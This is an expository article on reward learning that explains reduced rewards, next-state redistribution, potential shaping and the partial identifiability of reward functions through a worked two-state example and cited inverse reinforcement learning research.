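# Reduced reward functions and what data can reveal about a reward

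## Rewards, policies and learning a reward from data

Reward learning is the branch of machine learning that infers a reward function from data. A reward function assigns a number to each step an agent can take, and the agent's task is to collect as much reward as possible over time. Reward learning grew out of reinforcement learning, where a designer usually writes the reward function in advance. This is simple for chess, where a win counts 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, contrast chess with cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, which have no obvious formula. For such tasks, reward learning uses evidence from people, who may demonstrate the task, compare outcomes or score them.

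These methods are widely used. Developers of large language models fit a reward model to human comparisons between answers, then train the language model to score well on it. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes this procedure in detail. Rawat and Rust describe a 360-million-parameter reward function for Google Maps, which its developers fitted to 110 million trips. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%.

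Economists have worked on the same problem for decades under the name dynamic discrete choice. One of Rawat and Rust's examples is a study of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The study recovered consumers' preferences from their behaviour under that tax and used them to predict the effect of other tax rates. Denmark had little experience of lower taxes, so a summary of past behaviour could not have predicted their effect. Being able to make such predictions is the main reason to recover the reward and not just copy the behaviour.

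### States, actions and values

The standard model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a start distribution, a reward function and a discount. The start distribution gives the probability of each first state. At each step, the agent takes an action a in state s. The environment then produces a next state s′ with probability τ(s′ | s, a), which depends only on s and a, and the agent receives the reward R(s, a, s′). The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward that arrives after t steps by γᵗ.

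Many papers write the reward as R(s, a), without the next state. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this loses no generality as long as the transition probabilities stay fixed. The average of R(s, a, s′) over next states, called the reduced reward, then gives each policy the same expected reward as R(s, a, s′) does.

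A policy π gives a probability π(a | s) to each action in each state. An agent that follows it produces a trajectory of states and actions, and the return of the trajectory is its discounted total reward:

G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

The value function Vπ(s) is the expected return from state s under π. The Q-function Qπ(s, a) is the expected return when the agent first takes action a in s and follows π from then on. The Bellman equations tie them together:

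Qπ(s, a) = Σ τ(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γ Vπ(s′)], with the sum over s′

Vπ(s) = Σ π(a | s) Qπ(s, a), with the sum over a

The advantage, Aπ(s, a) = Qπ(s, a) − Vπ(s), measures how much the agent gains or loses by taking a instead of acting according to π. Averaging Vπ over the start distribution gives the expected return J(π). The policy ordering ranks all policies by J.

The optimal functions V⋆ and Q⋆ satisfy the same equations with a maximum over actions in place of the average. An action is optimal in s if it maximises Q⋆(s, a), and a policy is optimal if it takes only optimal actions in every state. Skalse and Abate note that this condition is slightly stronger than maximising J, because a policy can maximise J and still take suboptimal actions in states it never visits.

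A state-action pair is a state together with an action taken in it. The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted expected number of times the policy visits each pair, and these numbers add up to 1/(1 − γ). *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) rescales them to add up to 1, while Skalse and Abate count transitions instead of pairs. In every version, J is the dot product of the occupancies and the rewards, up to the rescaling. When pairs are counted, this is the sum of each pair's occupancy times its average reward. The occupancy measure does not depend on the reward, so for a fixed policy J is linear in the reward.

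### A two-state example

An environment with two states, 1 and 2, and two actions, stay and gamble, is small enough to solve by hand. Staying keeps the agent in its current state. Gambling puts it in state 1 or state 2 with probability 1/2 each, regardless of its current state. The agent starts in state 1, and the discount factor is 0.5.

| State | Action | Next state | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
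| 1 | stay | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | gamble | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | gamble | 2 | 1/2 | 4 |
| 2 | stay | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | gamble | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2 | gamble | 2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Suppose the agent gambles in both states. A gamble from state 1 pays 2 on average, a gamble from state 2 pays nothing, and both lead to the same mixture of next states. The Bellman equations become

V(1) = 2 + 0.5 × [½ V(1) + ½ V(2)]

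V(2) = 0 + 0.5 × [½ V(1) + ½ V(2)]

Subtracting the second from the first gives V(1) − V(2) = 2, and substituting that back gives V(1) = 3 and V(2) = 1.

This policy is optimal because staying once and then gambling forever gives a lower return from both states. From state 1 the return is 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5, which is less than 3. From state 2 it is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is less than 1. The optimal values are therefore 3 and 1, and staying has an advantage of −0.5 in both states.

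The occupancy measure shows where the other deterministic policies fall short. An agent that stays in state 1 never reaches state 2, so its choice in state 2 has no effect on J.

| Policy | Discounted visits to state 1 | Discounted visits to state 2 | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble in both states | 1.50 | 0.50 | 3.00 |
| Gamble in 1, stay in 2 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2.67 |
| Stay in 1 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |

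### From reward to behaviour

Inferring a reward from behaviour requires an assumption about how the reward produces the behaviour, which Skalse and Abate call the behavioural model. The simplest behavioural model is that the agent follows an optimal policy. But people make mistakes, and an optimal agent typically takes the same action every time it visits a state, which leaves an observer with little to measure.

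A Boltzmann-rational policy allows for mistakes. It takes every action with some probability, and better actions more often:

π(a | s) = exp(β Q⋆(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q⋆(s, b)), with the sum over all actions b

A large β brings the policy close to optimal, and a β near zero makes it almost uniform.

A soft-optimal policy instead maximises expected reward plus an entropy bonus with weight α, where entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the actions. The solution has the same exponential form, with 1/α in place of β and a "soft" Q-function in place of Q⋆. In the soft Q-function, α log Σ exp(Q(s′, b)/α) replaces the maximum over next actions. Q⋆ assumes optimal play after the present step, while the soft Q-function accounts for the agent's later randomness and the entropy bonus it earns. The two policies generally differ. In the two-state example, with α and β both equal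 to 1, both give gambling a probability of about 0.62 in each state, but only because staying is worth 0.5 less than gambling in both states.

Economists derive the soft-optimal policy from a different model, in which the agent always picks the best action but its reward includes a random shock that the observer cannot see. Kang proves that both models produce the same policy and the same distribution of trajectories when α = 1 and the shocks take a standard form (independent Gumbel variables with mean zero and unit scale). No record of states and actions can then distinguish the two models. Rawat and Rust prefer the economists' interpretation because they see no clear reason for a person to care about the entropy of a policy.

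All these models are approximations. Skalse and Abate cite evidence that people discount the future hyperbolically rather than by a constant factor per step, and that they are often sensitive to risk.

### Demonstrations, comparisons and scores

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from demonstrations. The data are a log of states, actions and next states from someone who acts on the unknown reward. Kang emphasises that the problem is inverse because the log does not include the rewards.

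Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, separate the task into an estimation problem and an inversion problem. Estimation can be done by counting. The share of visits to s on which the demonstrator took a converges to π(a | s), and a similar count gives the transition probabilities. A soft-optimal demonstrator eventually takes every action, so if every state is reachable from every other, both can be estimated as accurately as needed from a long enough log. The inversion problem is to find the reward that produced this policy, and a longer log doesn't help with it. Many methods handle both problems at once by choosing the reward that makes the recorded actions most likely.

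Comparisons ask less of people. A person looks at two fragments of behaviour, or two answers to the same prompt, and picks the better one. The usual statistical model is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring the first fragment depends on the difference between the two returns:

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(G₁ − G₂)))

Zeng and colleagues derive this formula by assuming that a person perceives each reward with some random error and picks whichever looks larger. In the two-state example, a gamble from state 1 that lands in state 2 gives 3 more reward than staying, so a person would prefer it with probability 0.95. A gamble that lands back in state 1 gives 1 less than staying, so a person would prefer it with probability 0.27. For a language model, the prompt is the state and the answer is the action.

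The third kind of data is a numerical score. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, rate fragments of behaviour from 1 to 10 and fit the reward by least squares so that the predicted rewards along each fragment add up to its rating. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, also mention scores from automatic verifiers and value estimates from search. Some developers convert scores into pairs before fitting, with mixed results, and Lee and colleagues prove that for linear reward models neither converting scores into pairs nor fitting them directly is always better. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) describes a method that uses coarser ratings, in which people label whole trajectories "good", "okay" or "bad".

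These sources overlap in practice. Metz and colleagues turn each demonstration into a comparison by treating it as preferable to random behaviour. They also use corrections and general descriptions as sources. They simulated six kinds of feedback in ten environments. In three environments, some kinds led to agents as good as the expert. In others, such as two of the simulated walking and swimming tasks, the agents did much worse than agents trained on the true reward.

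### What unlimited data leave open

A reward function is identifiable from a kind of data if unlimited data of that kind determine it uniquely, and partially identifiable if they only narrow it to a known set of alternatives. Partial identifiability is the normal case. Cao and colleagues trace the question of identifiability back to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether optimal control behaviour reveals the cost function behind it. They credit Russell's *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998) with observing that recovering a reward from behaviour is an ill-posed problem. Their extreme case is a constant reward, which makes every action optimal and is therefore compatible with any behaviour.

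Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, used the term "degeneracy" for the problem that the observed policy is optimal for a large set of rewards. They suggested choosing the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from the alternatives. This rule selects a single reward but adds no evidence that it is the true one.

The two-state example shows how wide the set can be. An observer who watches the optimal agent forever learns only that it always gambles. Replacing the payoff of 4 with any payoff above 8/3 leads to the same behaviour, so a payoff of 40 fits the data equally well, as does a reward of zero everywhere. Potential shaping gives other alternatives. It takes any function of states as a potential, then adds the discounted potential of the next state to the reward and subtracts the potential of the current state.

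Zeng and colleagues state that in general no unique reward maximises the likelihood of preferences from comparisons. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) explains why this is so for the Bradley–Terry model. The loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same constant to both does not change it.

How much this matters depends on what the reward is used for. For finding an optimal policy in the original environment, a payoff of 40 works as well as the true payoff of 4. The zero reward does not, because it makes staying in state 1 optimal too, and the true return from staying is 2 instead of 3. The payoff of 40 also fails if the environment changes so that a gamble reaches state 2 only one time in ten. The agent should then stay in state 1 under the true reward, but the payoff of 40 still makes gambling optimal.

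Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) turn this into a general condition in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Let f(R) be the unlimited data that a reward R would generate, and let g(R) be whatever the user wants to compute from the reward, such as an optimal policy. If the true reward is R⋆, a sound learning method may return any R′ with f(R′) = f(R⋆). The ambiguity is harmless if every such R′ also has g(R′) = g(R⋆).

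Any learned reward therefore raises two questions. The first is what unlimited data could determine about the reward and what must come from assumptions. The second is how a user can tell whether the learned reward is close enough to the true one to act on, since real data are finite and the learned reward will usually be somewhat wrong.

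## Reducing a reward to one number per state-action pair

A reward function over transitions can contain a lot of numbers. An environment with 100 states and 10 actions has 100,000 combinations of state, action and next state, and R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to each. But the agent chooses only the action. The environment then draws the next state, with probabilities that the agent cannot influence. For an agent that maximises expected return, the average reward of each of the 1,000 state-action pairs is enough:

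R(s, a) = Σ τ(s′ | s, a) R(s, a, s′), with the sum over s′

This average is the reduced reward. "Reduced" is only a descriptive label, and other papers use different names. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists "expected rewards for state-action pairs" next to the three-argument form. Detering, Grell and Meyer-Brandis (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Global-Local Control of Dynamic Networks*, use the term "expected one-step reward". Some papers start from the averages and give them no special name. For example, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the reward as a vector with one entry per state-action pair.

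In the two-state example, only gambling from state 1 requires averaging, and its reduced reward is 2. The reward vector is (1, 2, 0, 0), with the state-action pairs in the order (1, stay), (1, gamble), (2, stay), (2, gamble).

### Why expected return depends only on the averages

The proof takes three steps. Let rₜ be the reward at step t, so that J is the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so J = Σ γᵗ E[rₜ], where the sum is over all steps t. For infinitely many steps, this requires a discount below 1 and bounded rewards, which a finite environment always has.

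Next, consider only the cases in which the agent is in state s at step t and takes action a. The next state then has the distribution τ(s′ | s, a), whatever happened earlier and whatever led the agent to choose a. The average of rₜ over these cases is therefore R(s, a). Averaging over all pairs gives

E[rₜ] = Σ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) R(s, a), with the sum over s and a

Finally, put this into the formula for J and add up over time first. Each R(s, a) then has the weight

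η(s, a) = Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a), with the sum over t

which is the occupancy measure, and so

J(π) = Σ η(s, a) R(s, a), with the sum over s and a

This formula no longer contains the rewards of individual transitions. For the agent that always gambles in the two-state example, it gives 1.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 3, as before.

The second step makes no assumption about how the agent chooses its actions, so the result also holds for agents that remember the past. Detering and colleagues prove this general result for a regulator who injects capital into a network of banks. The reward in their model may depend on the next state, and the proof lets them apply standard results about learning algorithms that assume it does not. Yang (2023), in *A General Perspective on Objectives of Reinforcement Learning*, reaches a similar formula by repeatedly substituting the Bellman equation into itself. *Robustness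 in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) has a version for tasks with a fixed number of steps, where the reward may differ from step to step and the reduction leaves one number per state-action pair and step.

Two rewards with the same reduced reward therefore give every policy the same J, so they have the same policy ordering and the same optimal policies. Rewards with different reduced rewards can still have the same policy ordering. Potential shaping, for example, usually changes the reduced reward but not the ordering.

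The dot product also makes finding an optimal policy a linear problem. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour describe the possible occupancy measures by a balance condition. Apart from their rescaling, the condition is that the discounted visits to each state equal its start probability plus γ times the discounted visits that lead to it. For the agent that always gambles, half of its 2 discounted visits lead to state 2, so state 2 receives 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 visits. Finding an optimal policy means maximising a linear function, with the reduced rewards as its coefficients, over all vectors that satisfy the condition. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also allow penalties such as negative entropy and limits on expected safety costs. Neither involves the reward, so the reduced reward is still sufficient.

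Transition probabilities therefore affect J both by determining which states the agent visits and by serving as the weights in the average R(s, a). The second effect is easy to overlook because a vector such as (1, 2, 0, 0) doesn't show the probabilities used to compute it. Skalse and Abate keep the next state in their reward functions because some of their results compare several sets of transition probabilities, and R(s, a) can differ from one set to another.

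### Next-state redistribution

Suppose that gambling from state 1 pays 10 when the agent lands back in state 1 and −6 when it lands in state 2. The true payoffs are 0 and 4, so this reverses which outcome is better. But the average is again 2, so every policy has the same expected return under these payoffs as under the true ones.

S′-redistribution, or next-state redistribution, is Skalse and colleagues' term for any change to R(s, a, s′) that leaves R(s, a) the same for every state-action pair. If the reward for one possible next state goes up, the reward for another must go down, so that the changes cancel out when weighted by probability. The reward for a transition with probability zero can change freely. For example, staying in state 1 never leads to state 2, so a reward of a million for that transition would not affect the average.

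The two-state example has eight combinations of state, action and next state but only four averages, so four of the eight reward values are free. In the environment with 100 states and 10 actions, 99,000 of the 100,000 values are free.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is exactly the freedom that a Q-function leaves. If an observer knows the environment, a policy π and its Q-function, then the observer can determine the reward up to next-state redistribution and no further. The proof rearranges the Bellman equation:

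R(s, a) = Qπ(s, a) − γ Σ τ(s′ | s, a) Vπ(s′), with the sum over s′

Every term on the right-hand side can be computed from Qπ, π and τ, so the Q-function determines the reduced reward. Conversely, the Bellman equation has only one solution for a given reduced reward, so the reduced reward determines the Q-function. Two rewards therefore have the same Q-function exactly when they have the same reduced reward.

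The calculation is short for the policy that always gambles, whose values are V(1) = 3 and V(2) = 1:

| State | Action | Q | Discounted value of the next state | Reduced reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stay | 2.5 | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 | 1 |
| 1 | gamble | 3 | 0.5 × 2 = 1 | 2 |
| 2 | stay | 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | gamble | 1 | 0.5 × 2 = 1 | 0 |

The last column recovers the vector (1, 2, 0, 0). An observer cannot tell from the table whether the 2 came from (0, 4), from (10, −6) or from a guaranteed reward of 2.

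The same theorem covers the optimal Q-function and the soft Q-function. For the soft version, the proof subtracts the discounted soft value of the next state instead of Vπ. Anything calculated from one of these Q-functions leaves at least as much ambiguity about the reward. This includes optimal, Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal policies, so perfect knowledge of a demonstrator's policy cannot separate (0, 4) from (10, −6) either. A policy reveals less than a Q-function. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) proves that the only changes to a reward that preserve the policy ordering are redistribution, potential shaping and multiplication by a positive constant.

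### What happens when the transition probabilities change

In a fixed environment, redistribution is harmless if the goal is to maximise expected return. But people often learn a reward in one environment and use it in another. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a simulator whose transition probabilities differ slightly from those of the real world.

Suppose a gamble from state 1 now lands in state 2 with probability 3/4 and nothing else changes. The true payoffs average ¼ × 0 + ¾ × 4 = 3. Gambling in both states is still optimal and has a return of 4. The payoffs (10, −6) average ¼ × 10 + ¾ × (−6) = −2, so an agent that maximises this reward stays in state 1 forever, and its true return is 2 instead of 4. The user could not have predicted this from any amount of data on policies or Q-functions from the original environment.

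The next table adds the certain payment of 2 and a third environment, where a gamble from state 1 reaches state 2 only one time in ten. Each cell gives the reduced reward for gambling from state 1 and the optimal action in that state.

| Payoffs for landing in state 1 and in state 2 | Probability of state 2: 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 4 (true) | 2, gamble | 3, gamble | 0.4, stay |
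| 10 and −6 | 2, gamble | −2, stay | 8.4, gamble |
| 2 and 2 | 2, gamble | 2, gamble | 2, gamble |

The bottom row shows the result of storing only the reduced reward and using it in a new environment. The stored value is correct in the original environment. If a gamble reaches state 2 with probability 3/4, the stored value is too low, but the agent still chooses the right action. If the probability is only 1/10, the agent still gambles and gets a true return of 0.75, when staying would have given 2.

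The change in the environment can be small. With the payoffs (10, −6), staying becomes optimal once the probability of landing in state 2 exceeds 0.54. At that point, the true return from always gambling is about 3.18, so a shift of four percentage points makes the agent lose more than a third of the return it could have had.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any true reward and any two sets of transition probabilities τ₁ and τ₂, another reward can have the same reduced reward as the true one under τ₁ and any chosen values L(s, a) as its reduced reward under τ₂, for every state-action pair whose transition probabilities differ between τ₁ and τ₂. If the learner only has data that redistribution leaves unchanged, this other reward fits the data as well as the true one does. The data from the first environment therefore don't limit the reduced reward of these pairs in the second.

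The proof solves two linear equations for each pair. In the example, let x be the payoff for landing in state 1 and y the payoff for landing in state 2. The equation for the old environment is ½x + ½y = 2, and the equation for the target is ¼x + ¾y = L. The solution is x = 6 − 2L and y = 2L − 2. L = 3 gives the true payoffs (0, 4), L = −2 gives (10, −6), and L = 100 gives (−194, 198). With more than two next states, there is one unknown payoff for each next state but still only two equations. Two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other, so the equations always have a solution.

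This is a worst-case result. It shows that bad rewards fit the data, but not that a learning algorithm would choose one. An algorithm that penalizes large payoffs, for example, would avoid (−194, 198). The theorem also allows payoffs of any size, and when the probabilities change only slightly, it takes extreme payoffs to change the average much. If the probability of landing in state 2 rises from 0.50 to 0.51, the payoffs must be 202 and −198 to bring the average down from 2 to −2. In general, the reduced reward of a pair changes by at most the gap between its largest and smallest payoffs times the amount of probability that has moved. So if a user knows that the true payoffs lie in a narrow range and restricts the learner to that range, they can rely on the learned reward after a small change in the probabilities.

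The theorem also depends on rewards that can vary with the next state. If the learner considers only rewards of the form R(s, a), it cannot redistribute reward among next states. Skalse and colleagues note that a Q-function then identifies the reward uniquely. But this restriction helps only if the true reward does not depend on the next state. In the two-state example, the true reward does depend on it. The restricted learner would return a reward of 2 regardless of the next state, which is wrong when a gamble reaches state 2 one time in ten.

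A designer who writes a reward by hand can always avoid the dependence by adding auxiliary states. In the example, the agent could receive its 4 in a state called "has just won the gamble". Skalse and colleagues point out that this may not work for a learner, because the data may not record the auxiliary states. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that even when the true reward has the form R(s, a), the learner must know it up to a constant to have a guarantee for new transition probabilities. Demonstrations in one environment usually don't determine the reward that precisely.

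### Averaging over actions as well

If averaging over next states is safe in a fixed environment, one could also average over actions and keep one number per state. Many papers write the reward as R(s). *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker et al., 2025) describes a "reduction of arguments" that obtains r(s, a) by averaging over next states, and r(s) by also averaging over the policy's actions. Yang uses the same average over actions, written R_π(s), in the Bellman equation for a policy's value function.

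The subscript π is needed because the average over actions is weighted by the policy's action probabilities, so it changes with the policy. The average over next states is weighted by the environment's transition probabilities, which are the same for every policy. The resulting number per state correctly evaluates π but does not correctly compare π with other policies, and an agent needs the reward to make that comparison.

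In the two-state example, a policy that picks each action with probability 1/2 gets an average reward of 1.5 in state 1 and 0 in state 2. The next table shows the return of four policies under the reduced reward and under a reward that gives each state's average for every action.

| Policy | Return under R(s, a) | Return under the average over actions |
|---|---|---|
| Each action with probability 1/2 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
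| Gamble in both states | 3.00 | 2.25 |
| Gamble in 1, stay in 2 | 2.67 | 2.00 |
| Stay in 1 | 2.00 | 3.00 |

The random policy has the same return in both columns because the weights came from its own behaviour. The averaged reward gives the wrong return for the other three policies and ranks the worst of them highest. Staying in state 1 is now optimal because state 1 is the only state that gives a reward, and staying is the surest way to remain there. An agent that maximises the averaged reward would have a true return of 2 instead of 3.

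Better weights do not solve the problem, because even weights from the optimal policy can lead to a reward under which that policy is no longer optimal. The optimal policy here always gambles, which gives an average reward of 2 in state 1 and 0 in state 2. These averages correctly give the policy's own return of 3, but they also assign 2 to staying in state 1, although only gambling earns it, so staying appears to return 4.

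The same restriction applies to methods that separate the environment from the reward. Di Ventura and colleagues describe the successor representation, which records how often a policy is expected to visit each state, with later visits discounted. Multiplying each state's reward by its discounted visits and summing over states gives the policy's value, so a user can evaluate the policy on a new reward without simulating it again. If the reward depends on the action, however, the reward assigned to each state is an average over the policy's actions, and the user must recalculate it for every policy.

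Averaging over actions loses no information when all actions in a state have the same reduced reward. Whether to assume this about an unknown reward depends on the task.

### Objectives for which the first reduction fails

The proof that J depends only on R(s, a) relies on J being the expectation of a sum, which many other objectives are not. Yang remarks that the expected reward contains all the information needed to make a decision "under most notions of optimality", but that some criteria require the reward of each transition. Skalse and colleagues mention risk-sensitive reinforcement learning, in which the objective depends on more than the mean return, and leave its analysis to future work.

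A single choice in state 1, with no later steps, shows the problem. Staying gives a payoff of 1. Gambling gives 0 or 4, which is 2 on average, so an agent that maximises the expected payoff gambles. Suppose instead that the agent maximises the expected value of −exp(−x), where x is the payoff. This is a standard way to model risk aversion, and it makes losses count for much more than gains of the same size. For this agent, the gamble is worth as much as a certain payoff of about 0.67, so it prefers to stay. If gambling gives 10 or −6, which is still 2 on average, the gamble is worth as much as a certain loss of about 5.3. But if the agent receives only the reduced reward, it treats either gamble as a certain payoff of 2 and takes it. The reduction leads to the wrong action even though the payoffs are true and the environment has not changed.

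This failure can also occur without risk aversion. An agent that needs a payoff of at least 3, perhaps to repay a debt, has a 50% chance of success with the true gamble but appears to have none under the reduced reward. The reduction fails for the same reason when the objective depends on the variance, worst case or a quantile of the return.

The reward for a single transition, R(s, a, s′), can be an average, as R(s, a) is. In some tasks the payoff is random even when the state, action and next state are all given, and Skalse and colleagues then treat R(s, a, s′) as the mean payoff. This mean is enough for an agent that maximises expected return, but a risk-sensitive agent needs the whole distribution of payoffs, which no reward function of the form R(s, a, s′) contains.

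## How many reward functions give the same behaviour

Next-state redistribution changes a reward without changing expected return in a fixed environment. Many changes to the reduced reward also leave behaviour unchanged, and how many depends on what counts as the same behaviour. Two rewards may have the same soft-optimal policy, so that every action has the same probability under both. They may have the same policy ordering, so that the better of any two policies is the same under both. Or they may only have the same optimal policies.

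For a known entropy weight α, rewards with the same soft-optimal policy also have the same policy ordering, and rewards with the same ordering have the same optimal policies. Neither implication holds in reverse. In the two-state example, doubling all rewards preserves the ordering, but a soft-optimal agent with α = 1 gambles with probability 0.73 instead of 0.62. Raising the payoff of 4 to 40 preserves the optimal policy but changes the ranking of some other policies.

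### Potential shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, studied which changes to a reward leave the optimal policy unchanged. Multiplying the reward by a positive constant is one such change. Potential shaping is another. With a potential Φ, it replaces the reward with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The added terms work like a series of one-step loans. When the agent moves to s′, it receives γΦ(s′), and one step later it pays back Φ(s′). The later payment has an extra factor of γ in the return, so the two amounts cancel. After n steps, only the first repayment and the last loan remain:

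G′ = G − Φ(s₀) + γⁿ Φ(sₙ)

The last term goes to zero as n grows, because the potential is bounded in a finite environment. Shaping therefore lowers the return of every trajectory by the potential of its first state, and the agent's actions cannot change that amount.

Vπ(s) and Qπ(s, a) therefore both fall by Φ(s) for every policy, while the advantage stays the same. J(π) falls by the average potential of the start state. The doctoral thesis *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, 2025) also gives a converse, which Skalse proved with Farrugia-Roberts. If two rewards give returns that differ by the same constant on every sequence of states and actions from some state, including impossible sequences, the rewards differ by potential shaping.

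In the two-state example, let Φ(1) = 2 and Φ(2) = 0.

| Transition | True reward | Change | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in 1 | 1 | 0.5 × 2 − 2 = −1 | 0 |
| Gamble from 1, land in 1 | 0 | 0.5 × 2 − 2 = −1 | −1 |
| Gamble from 1, land in 2 | 4 | 0.5 × 0 − 2 = −2 | 2 |
| Stay in 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gamble from 2, land in 1 | 0 | 0.5 × 2 − 0 = 1 | 1 |
| Gamble from 2, land in 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

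The reduced reward changes from (1, 2, 0, 0) to (0, 0.5, 0, 0.5). The new values seem to describe someone who enjoys gambling and does not care which state they are in, although the true reward function gives a reward only in state 1. Every policy's expected return falls by exactly 2, so gambling forever now gives 1 instead of 3, and staying in state 1 gives 0 instead of 2.

Adding a constant c to every reward is a special case of potential shaping, with Φ = −c/(1 − γ) in every state. Φ can be chosen freely except in terminal states, where the episode ends. Skalse and colleagues require it to be zero there, because the potential added when the agent enters a state is cancelled only when it leaves, and the agent never leaves a terminal state.

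The loans cancel whatever the transition probabilities are, provided the discount is right. Suppose a gamble from state 1 reaches state 2 only one time in ten. The shaped payoffs of −1 and 2 then average −0.7, and the agent stays in state 1, as it should under the true reward. The effect of shaping on the reduced reward does depend on the transition probabilities:

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ τ(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s), with the sum over s′

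Restricting a learner to rewards of the form R(s, a) does not remove the ambiguity. Shaping by itself, with a potential that varies between states, would make the reward depend on the next state. But Skalse and Abate point out that combining shaping with redistribution replaces Φ(s′) with its average, so every potential still gives an admissible reward.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any change to the reward other than shaping and scaling may make the optimal policy suboptimal. A user who knows the transition probabilities has made such an assumption, so in a fixed environment more changes keep the optimal policy optimal.

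### Why a soft-optimal policy does not change

Optimal and Boltzmann-rational policies depend only on the optimal advantage, so shaping cannot affect them. Soft-optimal policies need a separate proof because the soft Q-function also counts the entropy bonus. Write W(s) for the soft value of a state. The two functions satisfy

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ τ(s′ | s, a) W(s′), with the sum over s′

W(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s, b)/α), with the sum over all actions b

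Kang proves the result by guessing the new soft Q-function and checking it. With the sign convention used here, the guess is Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

The first step is to find the soft value for this guess. Subtracting Φ(s) from every Q-value in state s multiplies each term in the sum by exp(−Φ(s)/α). Taking the logarithm turns this factor into a subtraction, so the soft value is W(s) − Φ(s).

The next step is to put the shaped reward and the new soft value into the right-hand side of the first equation:

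R(s, a) + γ Σ τ(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ Σ τ(s′ | s, a) [W(s′) − Φ(s′)]

The two sums that contain Φ(s′) cancel, leaving Q(s, a) − Φ(s), so the guess satisfies the equation. It is the only solution, because applying the right-hand side to any two Q-functions multiplies the largest difference between them by at most γ, while applying it to two different solutions would leave that difference unchanged.

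The policy's probability of taking action a in state s is exp(Q(s, a)/α) divided by the sum of the same expression over all actions. Shaping multiplies the numerator and the denominator by exp(−Φ(s)/α), so the factor cancels. In the two-state example with α = 1, shaping lowers the soft Q-value of staying in state 1 from 2.97 to 0.97 and that of gambling from 3.47 to 1.47. The difference remains 0.5, so the agent still gambles with a probability of 0.62.

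### All the rewards behind one policy

Apart from redistribution, reward functions with the same soft-optimal policy can differ only by shaping. Kang credits this result to Magnac and Thesmar's *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (2002), which proved it for the economists' model with random shocks. Cao and colleagues proved the corresponding theorem for agents with an entropy bonus.

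The proof starts from the logarithm of the policy. For a soft-optimal agent, α log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − W(s). Substituting the equation for Q and solving for the reward gives

R(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + W(s) − γ Σ τ(s′ | s, a) W(s′), with the sum over s′

An observer with unlimited data knows everything on the right-hand side of the equation except W. If two rewards R₁ and R₂ have the same policy, the logarithm is the same for both and cancels in R₂ − R₁. The remaining difference is potential shaping with Φ = W₁ − W₂.

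Cao and colleagues also show that W can be any function of states. For each W, the formula gives exactly one reduced reward for which W gives the soft values and π is the soft-optimal policy. The next table applies the formula to an agent that gambles with probability 0.62 in both states, again with α = 1.

| Chosen soft values of states 1 and 2 | Stay in 1 | Gamble in 1 | Stay in 2 | Gamble in 2 |
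|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | −0.97 | −0.47 | −0.97 | −0.47 |
| 1.95 and 1.95 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3.95 and 1.95 (true) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 10 | −0.97 | −2.97 | 4.03 | 7.03 |

An observer cannot tell from the agent's behaviour which state it would rather be in. State 1 is worth 2 more than state 2 under the true reward, but 10 less under the reward in the last row. The higher value of state 2 would make gambling from state 1 more attractive, but an immediate penalty of 2.97 offsets this. Cao and colleagues describe this as the basic difficulty of inverse reinforcement learning, because a choice depends on both the immediate reward and the value of the future, and the observer sees only their combined effect.

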